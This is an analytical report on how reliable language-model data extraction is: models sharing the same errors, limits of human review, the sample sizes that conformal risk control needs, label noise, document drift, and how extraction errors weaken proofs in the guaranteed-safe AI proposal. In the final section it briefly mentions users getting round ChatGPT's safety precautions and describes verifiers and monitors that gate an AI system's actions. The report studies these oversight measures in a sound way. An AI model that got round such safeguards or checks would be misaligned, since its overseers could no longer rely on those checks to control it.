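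Suppose that for half of one model's errors, the other model gives the same wrong value. The models then share a mistake on 2.5% of fields, and each makes a separate mistake on another 2.5%. If the separate mistakes never fall on the same field, both models are right on 92.5% of fields and agree on 95%. Of the answers they agree on, 2.5 / 95, or 2.6%, are wrong. A record of 100 fields would then have an average of 2.5 undetected errors instead of 0.25.

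In general, if each model has error rate e and the other repeats a share s of its errors, the error rate among agreed answers is se / (1 − 2e + 2se). For e = 5%:

| Share of errors repeated by the other model | Fields on which they agree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 90.5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 92.5% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 95.0% | 2.6% |
| 75% | 97.5% | 3.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 5.0% |

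The models agree more often as cross-checking becomes less useful. If two extractors agree on 97% of fields, that could be a good sign, but it could equally mean that the second one adds almost nothing.

*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) assumes independent errors when estimating the accuracy of its transcriptions of French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two models read each page, and a person settled their disagreements. A second pair of models and a second person did the same, and a final reviewer settled differences between the two results. Given the models' word error rates, Yi's formula gives an estimate of about one remaining error in 27,000 fields. On the one page that Yi checked in full, two errors remained in 380 fields.

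Both errors came from the print. A hyphen at a line break in the surname Taibout looks like a faded letter, and three of the four models wrote "Taitbout". The fourth wrote "Taihout", and the person choosing between the two wrong spellings picked the more common one. In the other, the accent on Douvillé had shrunk to a dot, and none of the models recorded it. Yi accepts that agreement between models can't catch such errors, since a bad image misleads every reader in the same way.

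### How often models share mistakes

The studies of paired extraction report enough data to compare the number of shared errors with the number expected if the models made errors independently. Besides the two already described, *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 48 fields from each of eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients.

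| Study | Models | Fields | Shared errors | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 2 | 391 | about 20 | about 4 |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | 2 | 384 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Sanlier and colleagues | 4 | 1,994 | 43 | about 2 |

The rows for Khan and Sanlier count cases where the models gave the same wrong answer, while the row for Vivekanantha counts cases where both models were wrong but not necessarily in the same way. In the first study, the models shared about half of each one's errors, so the 2.6% in the calculation above is a fair guess for a pair of good extractors. In the second, 15 of GPT-5.2's 25 wrong answers were shared.

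The paper on knee surgery reports more optimistic results. According to its abstract, at least one model was fully correct for 365 of the 384 fields (95.1%), but the counts in the paper add up to 339 (88.3%).

The models in these studies also shared their input. Sanlier and colleagues converted every paper to text with a single program, so any conversion error reached all four models. Conversion errors could explain some of the models' 43 errors, and so could mistakes in the experts' answers.

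*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same errors on a far larger scale, though not in extraction. It compared the answers of hundreds of models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one set, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the other, where it would give 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore share more of the errors they still make.

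Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that recent models often made the same mistakes when judging which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means they always fail together, and they failed together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At those accuracy levels, when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time.

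The paper turns correlation into an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Using models from different companies hardly helped, since leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's models. Small open-weight models made much more independent errors (a correlation of 0.07 with the leading models) but were also much less accurate. A majority vote of the three leading judges reached 93.3% accuracy, while a mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5%.

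Adding more models lowers the error rate only to a floor above zero, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves for models with equal pairwise correlation. Voting can also be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. Failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

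On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen was right. Similarly, 84 of the 100 documents in *ExtractBench Pro* were extracted perfectly by at least one of three systems, well above any single system's count. But getting that gain requires knowing which system to trust on each document. The solver that compares AWS's three translations of a chatbot's answer has the same problem when all three are wrong together.

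### Agreeing against the human answer

When two models agree with each other but contradict the human reference, it isn't obvious which is wrong. Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 to extract 21 fields from 536 papers that simulate the spread of COVID-19. People had extracted the same fields over about a year. Averaged over papers, agreement with the human answers was 78.0% for GPT-4.1 and 81.7% for GPT-5.0, and agreement between the two models was 82.4%.

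For a yes-or-no field recording whether a paper's simulation builds on an existing one, GPT-4.1 matched the human answer on 77.6% of papers and GPT-5.0 on 80.0%. The models agreed with each other on 87.1%. On the other 12.9%, exactly one model matched the human answer, because there were only two possible answers. Subtracting that 12.9% from the sum of the two match rates and halving the result shows that both models matched the human answer on 72.4% of papers. Both therefore contradicted it on 14.8%, or about 79 papers. If their errors were independent, both would have contradicted it on about 24.

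Cinar and colleagues suggest that when the two models agree with each other but not with the human data, the human data may be wrong. That is plausible, because the original pairs of reviewers had agreed on only 74% of answers before a third person settled their differences. But both models come from OpenAI and read the papers through the same software, and the team acknowledges that shared training data, the prompt or the software could produce the same pattern. They propose agreement between models as a way to detect possible errors and don't claim to have corrected the human data.

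Romanov and colleagues confirmed errors of this kind in published data on calcium binding. Nearly all of their seven models deviated from the data in the same places, and the data turned out to contain a wrong conversion factor, a wrong temperature and misplaced magnesium values. When models agree on an answer that differs from a human's, it is worth rechecking the paper before replacing the human's answer.

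### Why omissions get through

Among the answers on which Khan's two models agreed, precision was 1.00 and recall 0.92. Nearly every value that both models returned was right, and the remaining errors were facts that both had missed. If each missed fact was left as a blank field, the models would have agreed on roughly a hundred blanks, of which about one in five was wrong. The estimate is rough because the figures are averages over papers, but a person with limited time would do better to recheck the blanks than the values.

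These checks can miss omitted facts. When a model returns null, there is no quotation to look up and no value for a type or date rule to reject. Adding up the rows reveals a missing one only if the document prints a total. A model that stops at its length limit will usually stop in about the same place when rerun. If two models return null for the same field, a comparison counts their agreement as confirmation. Sanlier and colleagues left out the eight items for which all four models answered "not reported", so their figures don't cover shared omissions of that kind.

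Partial omissions are even harder to spot. Vivekanantha and colleagues marked an answer as partly right if, for example, it gave an average without its range. The two models gave the same fully or partly right answer in 342 fields, and 27 of those answers were incomplete.

Asking for more output recovers more of the expected results but also brings in irrelevant ones. In the calcium study, GPT-5.5 recovered 99.5% of the expected results but returned 2.7 extra entries for each expected one. The extras came from the papers but didn't answer the question, so somebody had to read through them.

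### A person at the end

Human review can in principle catch any of these errors, including omissions, if the reviewer reads the whole document. That takes about as much work as doing the extraction by hand, so most reviewers check only the entries they are given. It is hard to say how many errors they catch. The study by Gartlehner and colleagues doesn't show this, because it always paired Claude with a checker. None of the studies here gave people a mostly correct record with planted errors and counted how many they found.

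Indirect evidence suggests that human reviewers make mistakes when checking a model's entries. In the sepsis test by Oami and colleagues, two reviewers judged whether entries were wrong. Depending on the model, they agreed on 90% to 96% of background entries but only 76% to 87% of outcome entries. When two reviewers disagree about whether an entry is wrong, one of them has misjudged it, so at 76% agreement they must have misjudged at least 12% of the entries on average.

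A reviewer can also spoil correct entries. Suppose two models agree on 1,000 fields and 26 of those are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct entries leaves about 5 errors and adds about 10, for a total of 15. If the reviewer wrongly changes 3%, the total is about 34, which is more than the 26 errors before the review.

Yi recorded human errors of this kind. One person accidentally left every field of an entry blank, although the models had read part of it. The final reviewer saw two versions of the Douvillé entry and accepted the one without the accent. Yi also cites a 2025 study by Schroeder and colleagues, which found that seeing a model's labels made annotators more confident but no faster, and shifted their answers towards the model's.

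Showing people only the disputed fields avoids part of this problem, because a reviewer who sees two conflicting answers has to look at the page. It also saves effort. When Sanlier's four models gave four different answers, one of them had the right meaning in 96.2% of cases, so the reviewer mostly had to choose. Accepting unanimous answers, glancing at three-to-one votes and fully reviewing the rest would cut the work by about 59%, assuming a glance takes a fifth of the effort of a full review. The team didn't time reviewers to check that ratio. Under this plan, 4.7% of the automatically accepted answers would still be wrong in meaning. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a similar arrangement that flags at most about 10% of values, and reports that these included most of the wrong ones.

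Reviewers who see only disputed fields never see the shared errors. Estimating how many there are requires checking a random sample of the agreed answers too. Yi did this for one agreed field in each of 60 columns of the directories and found no errors, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.3%, the rate expected if errors were independent, would take about a thousand checks without an error.

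## What statistical guarantees can and cannot certify

Checking a random sample of accepted values, as Yi did with the medical directories, gives an upper limit on their error rate but does not lower it. Conformal risk control also lowers the error rate, by using labelled examples to decide which values to accept, and its upper limit holds with a stated probability. If the extractor is already good, this can keep errors among accepted values below 5% or 10% on documents like the labelled ones. Certifying an error rate of one in a thousand takes thousands of labelled values, and one in a million takes millions. The guarantee does not cover values that the extractor missed, and it can fail if the labels are wrong or the documents change.

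### Setting the threshold

Suppose Harrow & Lint's customer wants to enter invoice values without review, provided at most 10% of them are wrong. The customer needs a set of invoices whose correct values it knows, and a confidence score for every value the model extracts. The score could be the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, or the share of ten runs that returned the same value. Correct values should generally score higher than wrong ones, but the score doesn't have to be an accurate probability.

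Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, sets the threshold like this:

1. Run the extractor on the labelled examples, and record each one's score and error.
2. Start with a strict threshold that only the highest-scoring examples pass.
3. Take the error rate among the examples that pass and add a margin for chance. The sum is an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. If the bound is within the target, certify the threshold and try a slightly lower one. Stop at the first threshold that fails.
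5. Use the lowest certified threshold. Accept new outputs that score at least that much and send the rest to a person.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to fall from the true mean:

upper bound = observed error rate + √( ln(2/d) / 2n )

Here n is the number of labelled examples that pass the threshold, ln is the natural logarithm, and d is the accepted chance that the bound is too low.

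One of Kotte's datasets has 600 JSON extraction tasks, of which 360 set the threshold and 240 test it. The average error, measured as one minus the F1 of each task's fields, is 3.3%. If all 360 examples pass the threshold, the margin at 90% confidence (d = 0.1) is √(3.00 / 720), or about 6.5 percentage points, so the upper bound on the error is about 9.8%. The threshold just meets a 10% target, but most of the 9.8% is an allowance for chance. With the same observed error, a bound of 5% would take about 5,400 examples.

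Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the errors vary as much as possible. Bernstein's inequality uses the observed variance, which is low for this dataset, and reduces the bound to about 6.4%. Kotte also tests a method that works like a series of bets, with a stake that starts at 1, grows when an example's error is below the target and shrinks when it is above. If the true error rate exceeds the target, the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold, so tenfold growth certifies the threshold at 90% confidence.

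Kotte's software tests up to 200 thresholds in sequence and stops at the first failure. If it could choose freely among them, it might pick one that passed by luck. Because it stops at the first failure, it can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most d.

### A guarantee on average

The method's original version, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, makes a weaker promise. For errors between 0 and 1, it requires

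(n × observed error + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

With 360 examples and an observed error of 3.3%, the left side of the inequality is only 3.6%. But the guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with new labelled examples, so any one threshold may well let through more errors than the target allows.

The original proof also requires that a stricter setting never increases the error. The error rate among accepted values can violate this condition, because raising the threshold may remove a larger share of the right values than of the wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the error can exceed the target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extend the method to losses that don't meet the condition. Kotte's step-by-step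 testing doesn't need it. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) uses a similar test to decide which invoice and order-form fields can skip human review.

### How much the system has to withhold

If the extractor's error rate is above the target, the system has to withhold some outputs, whatever statistical method it uses. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the target is 10%. Even if the system withholds only wrong outputs, it has to withhold 156 of them, which leaves 84 wrong outputs among 844, or just under 10%.

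For the general formula, let m be the base risk, a the target and p the share of outputs that the system accepts. Errors among accepted outputs make up at most a × p of the total. The share withheld is 1 − p, and at worst all of those are completely wrong. So

m ≤ a × p + (1 − p), which rearranges to 1 − p ≥ (m − a) / (1 − a).

Kotte's abstention floor, the smallest share of outputs that must be withheld to meet a risk target, is (base risk − target) / (1 − target). For a base risk of 24% and a target of 10%, it is 0.14 / 0.90, or 15.6%. For a base risk of 2% and a target of 0.1%, it is 0.019 / 0.999, or 1.9%. The floor is higher if no output can be completely wrong, because withholding an output then removes less error. For example, if the largest possible error is 0.5, the floor in the first case rises to 35%.

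A system reaches the floor only if it gives its lowest confidence scores to wrong outputs. In practice, it also withholds some correct ones. If q is the share of withheld outputs that are wrong, the system has to withhold a fraction (m − a) / (q − a) of all its outputs.

| Share of withheld outputs that are wrong | To get from 24% errors to 10% | To get from 2% errors to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | withhold 15.6% | withhold 1.9% |
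| 50% | 35.0% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 93.3% | 7.6% |
| 10% | impossible | 19.2% |

If the scores don't distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones at all, the outputs that pass have the same error rate as the rest, and the system has to withhold everything.

### Open models and the floor

Kotte tested six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. The tasks were finding names in text, answering general-knowledge questions, taking multiple-choice exams and filling in JSON records. The tests used six confidence scores and four targets from 5% to 20%, for a total of 716 configurations.

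Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of the 716 configurations, Bernstein's 72 and the betting method 80. Of those 80, 72 came from the 88 configurations on the JSON tasks and eight from the 628 on the other seven datasets. None of the certified configurations exceeded its target on the test data, and only one did when Kotte repeated the experiment with other random splits.

The minimum share of outputs a model must withhold to meet the target explains most of this pattern. Average error was 3.3% on the JSON tasks and between 33% and 80% on the other datasets. Larger models made fewer errors, but still too many. On names in news articles, base risk was 42% for the smallest Qwen model and 24% for the largest. Even the largest therefore had to withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs to meet a 10% target, and no method certified it at that target.

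The number of examples also mattered. With 360 examples, Hoeffding's bound has a margin of 6.4 points, so at a 5% target it certified none of the JSON configurations and could not have certified even a perfect extractor.

The confidence scores were often weak too. On the JSON tasks, the best score ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best score reached 71% on names in news articles and 60% on science exams. Combining several scores never certified a configuration that no single score could certify on its own.

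The models Kotte used are well behind today's, which make fewer errors and so have lower floors. But the JSON tasks follow templates, so real paperwork would probably be harder to certify.

### Similar accuracy, very different amounts withheld

Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, had two models mark body parts and findings in 100 chest X-ray reports that physicians had annotated. The confidence score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which falls sharply when one token has a low probability. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50 give a score of 0.79.

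At a 10% error target, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick withheld 19.6% of its extractions and GPT-4.1 withheld 59.3%. Their overall accuracy was similar, with F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.83, but 13.5% of Llama's extractions were wrong, against 20.2% of GPT-4.1's. If their confidence scores had ranked every wrong extraction below every correct one, Llama could have met the target by withholding about 4% and GPT-4.1 by withholding about 11%. Each withheld roughly five times that minimum because its scores ranked errors badly. GPT-4.1 in particular often gave near-certain probabilities to wrong extractions.

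Neither model met the target. On the half of the data that Shrestha and Kim kept for testing, 13.0% of the extractions accepted from Llama were wrong, as were 12.4% of those from GPT-4.1. Their procedure picks the lowest threshold at which the observed error is within the target, and adds no margin for chance. With Hoeffding's margin, it would probably have accepted nothing from GPT-4.1. That margin would be about five points, because GPT-4.1 had roughly 600 accepted examples in the half that set the threshold, and no threshold brought its observed error down to 5%.

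### Fields from one document are not independent

The formulas above assume independent examples, but errors cluster within documents. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, measured the effect using 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from the text of 800 receipts. In that data, 1,000 fields carried only as much information as 400 to 550 independent ones.

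Gurram repeatedly used half of the receipts to set a threshold and the other half to test it, with a 10% target. This was a hard test because only 49% of the fields were right according to the automatic labels.

| Type of guarantee | Fields accepted | Errors among them | Splits over target |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| 90% confidence, fields treated as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
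| 90% confidence, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 90% confidence, whole documents as the examples | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The method in the first row meets its target on average, but nearly half of the individual splits exceeded it. An office that calibrates its system once can't know whether its own split is one of these. Only the method in the last row makes assumptions that match how documents arrive, and it accepted nothing in 19 of the 40 splits. It also bounds the average error rate per document, which is slightly different from the error rate per field.

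Gurram also found that learning the confidence score from the same labels used to set the threshold makes the score look more reliable than it is. With shared labels, the program accepted 41.6% of fields, but 12.7% of those were wrong, and the error rate exceeded the target in 95% of splits. Using separate labels for the two steps fixes the problem but leaves fewer labels for each.

### What a low error rate costs to prove

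At very low error rates, Hoeffding's inequality requires more examples than necessary, and a simpler calculation works better. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, that chance has to be at most 5%, which takes about 3/p examples with no errors. If one error appears, the number needed rises to about 4.7/p.

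| Error rate to rule out | Examples needed with no errors | With one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

For comparison, Hoeffding's formula would need about 1.8 million error-free examples to rule out 0.1%.

An extractor also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. If its true error rate is 0.05%, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 3,000 examples. To have a 90% chance of passing, it needs an error rate of about one in 28,000.

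If errors were independent, a field error rate of 0.01% would make 99% of 100-field records perfect. Confirming that field error rate takes 30,000 labelled fields. Confirming the 99% figure directly takes 300 records without a mistake, which is also 30,000 fields. Clustering of errors within records doesn't affect the record-level test if the records themselves are independent.

Software engineers ran into the same limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, observing a single failure would take about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years.

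Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Using failure data from six programs, they estimated that just finding the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified.

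Extraction has an advantage over flight software in that it can run much faster in testing than in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month could meet their target after 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But they warn that someone also has to decide whether each answer is right. An extractor can read millions of invoices quickly, but at one minute per value, one person would need about 28 years of full-time work to supply three million correct values to check against.

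Generated documents like those in *ExtractBench Pro* come with exact answers, so nobody has to label them by hand. But extracting three million values from generated invoices without error would certify the extractor only on generated invoices, and real ones may differ. A program can check directly for malformed records and invented quotations, so these errors need no sampling.

### Averages hide bad groups

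Even when a guarantee holds across all extracted values taken together, the error rate for some of them can be far above the target. Shrestha and Kim also had GPT-4.1 extract facts from 1,000 American drug labels. Only 2.3% of about 110,000 extractions were wrong, so at a 5% target the method accepted all of them. But 25.7% of the extractions from the section on use in children were wrong. That section supplied under 2% of the extractions and about a fifth of the errors.

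The remedy is a separate threshold for each group. When Shrestha and Kim did this, the system withheld all extractions from the section on children, 59.8% of those about drug interactions, and 41.5% of those about contraindications, but still accepted all of those about adverse reactions.

Each group then needs its own labels. An office that wants to rule out a 1% error rate for each of thirty types of field needs about 9,000 error-free examples instead of 300. In Gurram's results on the receipts, splitting fields into three groups by how clearly the software could locate them on the page raised the share accepted from about 9% to 17%. On a set of scanned forms, where the model made fewer errors, the same split cut the share from 28% to 15% because each group had fewer labels.

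Group-wise thresholds provide guarantees only for the groups someone has defined. For example, if the groups are field types, most of the values extracted from one supplier's unusually laid-out invoices can still be wrong.

### Missing values have no score

A value that the model never returned has no confidence score. In the X-ray study, GPT-4.1 missed about 14% of the physicians' findings. At the 10% target, the system correctly accepted only about 40% of the findings. It sent most of the others to a reviewer, but not the ones the model had missed.

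In a form with fixed fields, a null can have a confidence score like any other answer, so the system can send doubtful nulls to a person to check. This doesn't work for lists, because a missing row leaves no entry to score.

*Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that everything kept is right from guarantees that nothing relevant is missing. An earlier method of the second kind, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, lowers the threshold for keeping an item until the average share of missed items is within the target. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) applies the idea to choosing the important sentences of a text. The method can recover only items on a list of candidates, such as all the sentences in a document.

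Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use this approach to find omissions in medical summaries. One model scores every sentence in the source for importance and for whether the summary leaves it out. The system then shows a clinician the sentences that score high on both. Bedi and colleagues set the two thresholds so that, with 95% confidence, the average share of omissions the clinician doesn't see is at most 15%. This requires at least 19 labelled documents, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 5%. A 1% limit would require about 300.

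The system showed clinicians about 90% of the omissions in all five collections of documents. To do this, it displayed 26% to 29% of the source sentences for short documents and 62% to 72% for long ones, so clinicians had to reread most of a long document. Even so, in a small trial with 75 reviews, the share of omissions caught rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer.

### The labels contain errors

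The guarantee assumes the labels are correct. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, report that every public benchmark they examined had many wrong or inconsistent reference answers, and that many apparent model errors were actually errors in those answers. They don't give an error rate, and they work for Cleanlab, which sells software for finding such errors. Carefully made reference answers also contain mistakes. Human reviewers extracting data from medical trials got about a tenth of the entries wrong.

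Random errors in the right-or-wrong labels usually make the system too cautious. Suppose an extractor is wrong 3.3% of the time and 10% of its labels are flipped at random. Its apparent error rate becomes 0.033 × 0.9 + 0.967 × 0.1, or 12.6%, so it seems to miss a 10% target that it actually meets. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this kind of label noise on a science quiz. Flipping 10% of the labels cut the share of questions answered from 84.9% to 8.5%, and the error rate stayed within the target. *IntroConformal* (2026) and *SCOPE* (2026) found the same pattern on image descriptions and on models that judge other models.

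Mistakes that the labels share with the extractor are more dangerous because they count as correct answers. If both are wrong in the same way on 2% of fields, 3,000 examples with no apparent errors would seem to rule out an error rate of 0.1%, when the true rate is at least 2%. Labels written by models are especially prone to this, since models often make the same mistakes. Bedi and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-5 to label omissions and the smaller GPT-5 mini to score them. They checked 46 documents with clinicians and found that GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians nearly as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. They state that their guarantee holds only relative to the labels.

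Relabelling a sample by hand can show which way the labels err. Gurram had three people judge 149 accepted fields without seeing the automatic labels. Two fields (1.3%) were wrong, far below the 10% target. On the receipts, 21% of the values that the automatic labels marked wrong were correct, and the audit found no wrong value that the labels had marked correct. The automatic labels therefore overstated the error rate in this case, so the guarantee was more conservative than it appeared.

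If a team rechecks only the apparent errors, its measured error rate will fall, because it corrects the label mistakes that count against the extractor and misses those that count in its favour. The rechecked sample therefore has to include values that the labels mark as correct.

### The documents change

The guarantee also assumes that the extractor stays the same and that any new document could just as easily have been among the labelled ones. It no longer holds when a supplier changes its template, the buyer expands into another country or the provider updates the model. Suppose an extractor gets 2% of values wrong on familiar invoices. If 5% of the values now come from a new kind of invoice on which it gets 40% wrong, the overall error rate nearly doubles, to 3.9%.

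In an extreme test, Kotte set thresholds on one dataset, such as news articles, and applied them to a harder one, such as social media posts. The error rate among accepted outputs exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. In the other two, the system accepted almost nothing.

These transfers don't show how often a valid guarantee fails. Kotte reports that no name-finding or question-answering configuration was certified at 10% risk, even on its original dataset. The base risk on the new datasets was also at least 40%, so any method would have had to withhold at least a third of the outputs to reach 10%.

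A method that adjusts the threshold as results come in did no better. Its errors exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers at every adjustment speed tested. But the rule printed in the paper lowers the threshold when errors exceed the target, which would let more outputs through. If the software followed the same rule, this result is weak evidence against adaptive methods.

Kotte also tried a monitor that keeps a running upper bound on the error at each threshold and accepts outputs only while the bound is within the target. In all 16 transfers it accepted nothing, so it never exceeded the target. On the JSON tasks, where 10% error was achievable, it accepted 65% of one model's outputs, and none of those were wrong.

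This monitor needs the correct answer for every output, including the withheld ones, but an office with those answers wouldn't need the extractor. Kotte proves that a monitor given correct answers only for accepted outputs can't provide the same guarantee when the documents can change arbitrarily. The documents could change so that the first accepted output is wrong, making the error rate at that point 100%.

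The practical substitute is to label a small random sample of accepted values regularly and reset the threshold when the error rate rises. Separate thresholds for each group also help, because they stay valid if only the mix of groups changes. Sampling detects large changes quickly. If an office checks 100 values a week, a jump from 1% to 10% errors will usually be obvious within a week. But if the error rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the office would go from finding about one error every ten weeks to one every five, and it could take more than a year to detect the change.

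## What a verified world model needs from its input facts

A safety proof may rely on hundreds of extracted facts, and a single wrong one can make it worthless. It therefore leaves less room for error than a task like paying invoices, which an office can do without knowing whether its error rate is 0.1% or 0.2%. Researchers who want such proofs for AI systems have written much more about uncertainty in how the world behaves than about mistakes in the facts that describe its current state. A proof can allow for extraction errors in several ways, but each rests on an assumption that may not hold. For the few facts that matter most, it is usually better to get the value some other way or to have a person confirm it.

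### The guaranteed-safe proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a 2024 position paper by 17 researchers, including David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that testing can reveal unsafe behaviour but can't rule it out. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

For AI systems that could do serious harm, the team proposes a checker between the system and the world. An action the system suggests goes ahead only if a verifier can show that it meets the safety specification in the world model. Nobody has to understand how the AI system works inside. The guarantee can be a proof that the chance of harm is below a stated limit, rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

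The paper suggests several ways to handle an imperfect model. Where researchers can estimate how likely different behaviours are, the model should include those probabilities. Where they can't, as with a person whose next move is unpredictable, the model should contain every behaviour the person might show, and the verifier should check them all. Once the system is running, a monitor should compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup if they don't match.

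Facts extracted from documents usually enter such a model as initial conditions, which describe its starting state. The paper covers these in a footnote, which explains that even knowing physics perfectly wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. Researchers would have to infer those facts from data and treat them cautiously.

### Where the work stands in 2026

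Dalrymple later launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It was originally meant to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in fields such as energy and supply chains, but the plan has changed a good deal. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said the agency had stopped funding specialised models for the programme because general-purpose models were likely to gain the same abilities anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency then dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical equipment and shifted its focus to cybersecurity.

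Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million has moved to tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs, and that the programme will end in late 2027. ARIA is also backing eight new projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

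This takes the programme to the field where input facts cause the least trouble, because source code is already a formal text that a verifier can read exactly, without extraction from prose. But Ammann lists possible later uses that would depend on extraction, such as combining health records. According to the plan, as AI produces more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. Extracted facts are among those assumptions.

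### From the proof to the facts

The case for worrying about extraction runs as follows:

1. A verifier proves that a plan meets the specification in the model.
2. The proof applies to the world only if the model has the facts right.
3. A language model extracted those facts, and it gets a known share of them wrong.
4. So the guarantee about the world can be no stronger than that error rate allows.

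Supporters and critics of the proposal agree that the proof is about the model. Each fact the proof uses must be either correct or wrong in a harmless direction. If the extractor records Harrow & Lint's total of £1,488 as £14,880, the payment program pays too much and violates its specification. If it records £1,240, the program pays too little, which the specification allows. Mistakes in facts the proof doesn't use do no harm.

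The argument's weakest assumption is that the error rate is known, because the rate for some fields or suppliers can be much higher than the average. Some facts come from a sensor or a database, so they never pass through an extractor.

The conclusion limits only what anyone can show about a plan's safety. A plan may turn out to be safe even though half the facts behind it are wrong, but a guarantee of safety is only as good as the evidence for it, including the evidence about those facts.

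### The error budget

Suppose a proof uses k facts and each is wrong with probability at most e. The chance that at least one of them is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances:

chance that any fact is wrong ≤ e + e + … + e = k × e

If a proof relies on k facts, each with a chance of at most e of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most k × e. This limit holds whether or not the errors are independent, because adding the chances counts a case with two wrong facts twice, which can overstate the total but never understate it. If the proof also allows a chance d of harm when all the facts are right, the total chance of harm is at most d + k × e.

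For 200 facts with an error rate of 0.1%, k × e is 20%. Even if a verifier has shown that the chance of harm in the model is one in a million, this reasoning supports only an 80% guarantee about the world. The true chance that some fact is wrong depends on how the errors cluster:

| How errors occur among the 200 facts | Chance that at least one is wrong |
|---|---|
| Never two at once | 20% |
| Independently | 18% |
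| In blocks of ten, with all ten wrong together | 2% |
| All 200 wrong together | 0.1% |

Extraction errors cluster, so the real figure is probably below 20%. But justifying a lower figure requires measuring the clustering on the documents in question.

To keep the chance of any wrong fact to 1%, the error rate for each fact has to be at most 1% divided by k. The last column of the next table gives the number of independent labelled values that an extractor would have to extract without error to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets this limit.

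| Facts the proof uses | Error rate allowed per fact | Error-free labelled values needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 200 | 0.005% | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 |

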